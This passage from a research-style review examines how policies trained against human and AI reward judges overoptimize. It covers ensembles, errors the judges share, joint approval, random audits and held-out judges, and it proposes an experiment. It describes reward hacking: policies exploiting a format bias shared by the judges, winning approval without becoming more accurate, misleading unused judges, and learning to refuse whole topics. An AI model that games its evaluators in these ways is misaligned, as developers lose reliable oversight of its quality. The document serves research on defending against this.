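Coste and colleagues treated a gold reward model's scores as the truth and, in some tests, made 25% of the training labels wrong to mimic human disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule overoptimized, and the average overoptimized only with the noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

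*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and found less reason to combine reward models' scores cautiously. Averaging the scores usually performed best or close to it, and taking the minimum did worse overall, though the differences were small. The diversity of the reward models mattered more. Summaries chosen by averaging five separately pretrained models beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single model.

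*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) still favors taking the minimum, in an ensemble that needs less compute because its members share most of their network. The disagreement may be due to how noisy the individual models are. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summary task, the cautious rules did slightly better than the average when the reward models were small.

When there are only two judges and the policy isn't fooling either of them, taking the lower score loses nearly all the benefit of having a second judge. For the similar human and AI from earlier sections, the lower score has an error variance of 0.98, even after correcting for its lower mean. An equally weighted average has an error variance of 0.85, and the AI alone has 1.

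### Errors that every judge shares

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, one answer format appeared in about 8% of the training examples, both among those people had preferred and among those they had not. After training against the ensemble, the policy used that format in about half of its answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a larger ensemble removes independent errors, and that the policy then converges on whatever the members' shared bias favours.

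Yue and Vance found the same with false rejections. When one AI judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Training on a majority vote of five judges still made the two models refuse questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

Training also favours errors that the human and AI judges share over errors that only one of them makes. Suppose one trick adds two points to the AI's score only, while another adds two points to both the AI's and the human's. With equal weights, the first trick raises the combined score by one point and the second raises it by two. Under the idealised RLHF formula from the previous section, with λ at 0.25, training multiplies the relative frequency of the first trick by e⁴, or 55, and of the second by e⁸, or about 3,000. If the developer uses the lower of the two scores instead, the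 first trick adds nothing when the human's score is already the lower one, but the second still adds two points.

A combined rating from a human and an AI should therefore be harder for a model to exploit in training than one from two AI models, because the errors of a human and an AI overlap less. But the evidence that they overlap less comes from outputs that nobody had optimised against the judges. The overlap is probably larger among the outputs that become common when a model is trained on a combined rating.

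### What protective rules cost

One defence is to reward an output only if both judges approve it. In this example, the human figures are close to those Wen and colleagues reported for programs, and the rest are invented.

| Share of bad outputs approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| By the human | 30% | 48% |
| By the AI | 20% | 60% |
| By both, if errors are independent | 6% | 29% |
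| By both, if the error correlation is 0.5 | 15% | 41% |

Joint approval still helps after training, but much less if the judges share errors. It also rejects more good outputs than either judge alone. If the human wrongly rejects 20% of good outputs and the AI 10%, and these errors are independent, joint approval rejects 28%. Yue and Vance's results suggest that false rejections are especially harmful when they are concentrated in one kind of question, because the policy may learn to avoid those questions altogether. Developers should therefore check rejections by topic.

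Random audits require trusted labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the AI evaluator the true answers to 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the late collapse. For a run with 100,000 prompts, that means 1,000 trusted answers.

Audits can also work as a deterrent. Suppose a bad output earns 1 point if it fools the judges and escapes an audit, but loses P points if an audit catches it. If the developer audits a share a of outputs, fooling the judges stops paying once

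aP > 1 − a.

P must then exceed 19 if the developer audits 5% of outputs, and 99 if it audits 1%. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly fail 2% of good outputs, then with 5% audits and a penalty of 19, a good output loses only 0.02 points on average. But that average comes from rare drops of 20 points, which make the training signal noisier.

A third option is to keep one judge out of training and use it only to check progress. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) does this with a hidden answer key and tracks the gap between the judge's approval rate and true accuracy. If approval rises from 60% to 85% while accuracy goes from 55% to 56%, the gap grows from 5 to 29 percentage points, which clearly suggests that the policy is winning the judge's approval without becoming much more accurate.

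Holding a judge out means training on less information. In the previous section's best-of-100 example, using the AI alone instead of the optimal combination lowered the gain in quality by about 5%. The developer also has to pay for the human's checks. Rating 200 outputs at each of ten points in training takes 2,000 ratings, and each estimated approval rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

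The held-out judge must also make different mistakes from the training judge. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more overoptimization when they evaluated their policies with a model that had not learned from the same preference data than with one that had. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the outputs misled even GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) show that random mistakes by a single held-out judge look exactly like errors that all the training judges share. They recommend two checks whose errors are independent, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

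The developer can also refit the judges or their weights during training. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, the judge trained alongside the policy. Its accuracy on the policy's latest outputs repeatedly fell and recovered, while it could still recognise earlier ones. This required no extra labelling, because the researchers already knew which abstracts were real. Where labels have to be collected, re-estimating one weight on 50 new audited items in each of ten rounds would take 500 items. Training a new reward model in each round on 2,000 comparisons, about the minimum for beating chance in the 2022 experiments, would take 20,000 comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, describes one system that trains its reward model on the policy's own recent behaviour. The survey still lists robustness under sustained training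 as an open problem.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) changes the task rather than the judge. Two copies of the policy argued against each other in front of a weaker AI judge, which made the policy less likely to exploit the judge.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained policies against the same human and AI judges with different weights. The closest is a small test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy's summaries beat those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the labels came only from humans. The test used only one mixture, so it gives little evidence about other weights.

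Two newer methods use a small number of human labels to correct the bias in many AI labels, much as prediction-powered inference does for averages. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops one for language models. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the other to image generators and gets results competitive with full human labelling while using far fewer human labels. Neither paper addresses which weights still work once a policy has adapted to them.

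A suitable experiment would use tasks with hidden reference answers, such as programming problems with thorough tests. People can't rate every output during training, so a reward model trained on their ratings would have to supply the human score. The researchers would train three policies at each human weight (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and three more on the lower of the human and AI scores, for a total of 18. The policies and both judges should see the whole task, to avoid the problems that Chandna and colleagues found.

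The researchers would compare true accuracy at equal amounts of drift from the starting model. They would also measure each judge's error rate and the correlation between the judges' errors before and after training. New human raters would have to judge outputs from all 18 policies and the starting model. With 250 outputs per model, three raters per output and ten minutes per rating, this would take about 2,400 hours, 16 times as many as the study by Wen and colleagues. A smaller version with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 and one rater per output would take about 420 hours.

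The most useful result would be whether the weight that best fits the starting model's outputs also produces the most accurate policy. If it does, an audit before training is enough to set the weight. If another weight produces a more accurate policy, the difference is the accuracy a developer loses by relying on that audit.
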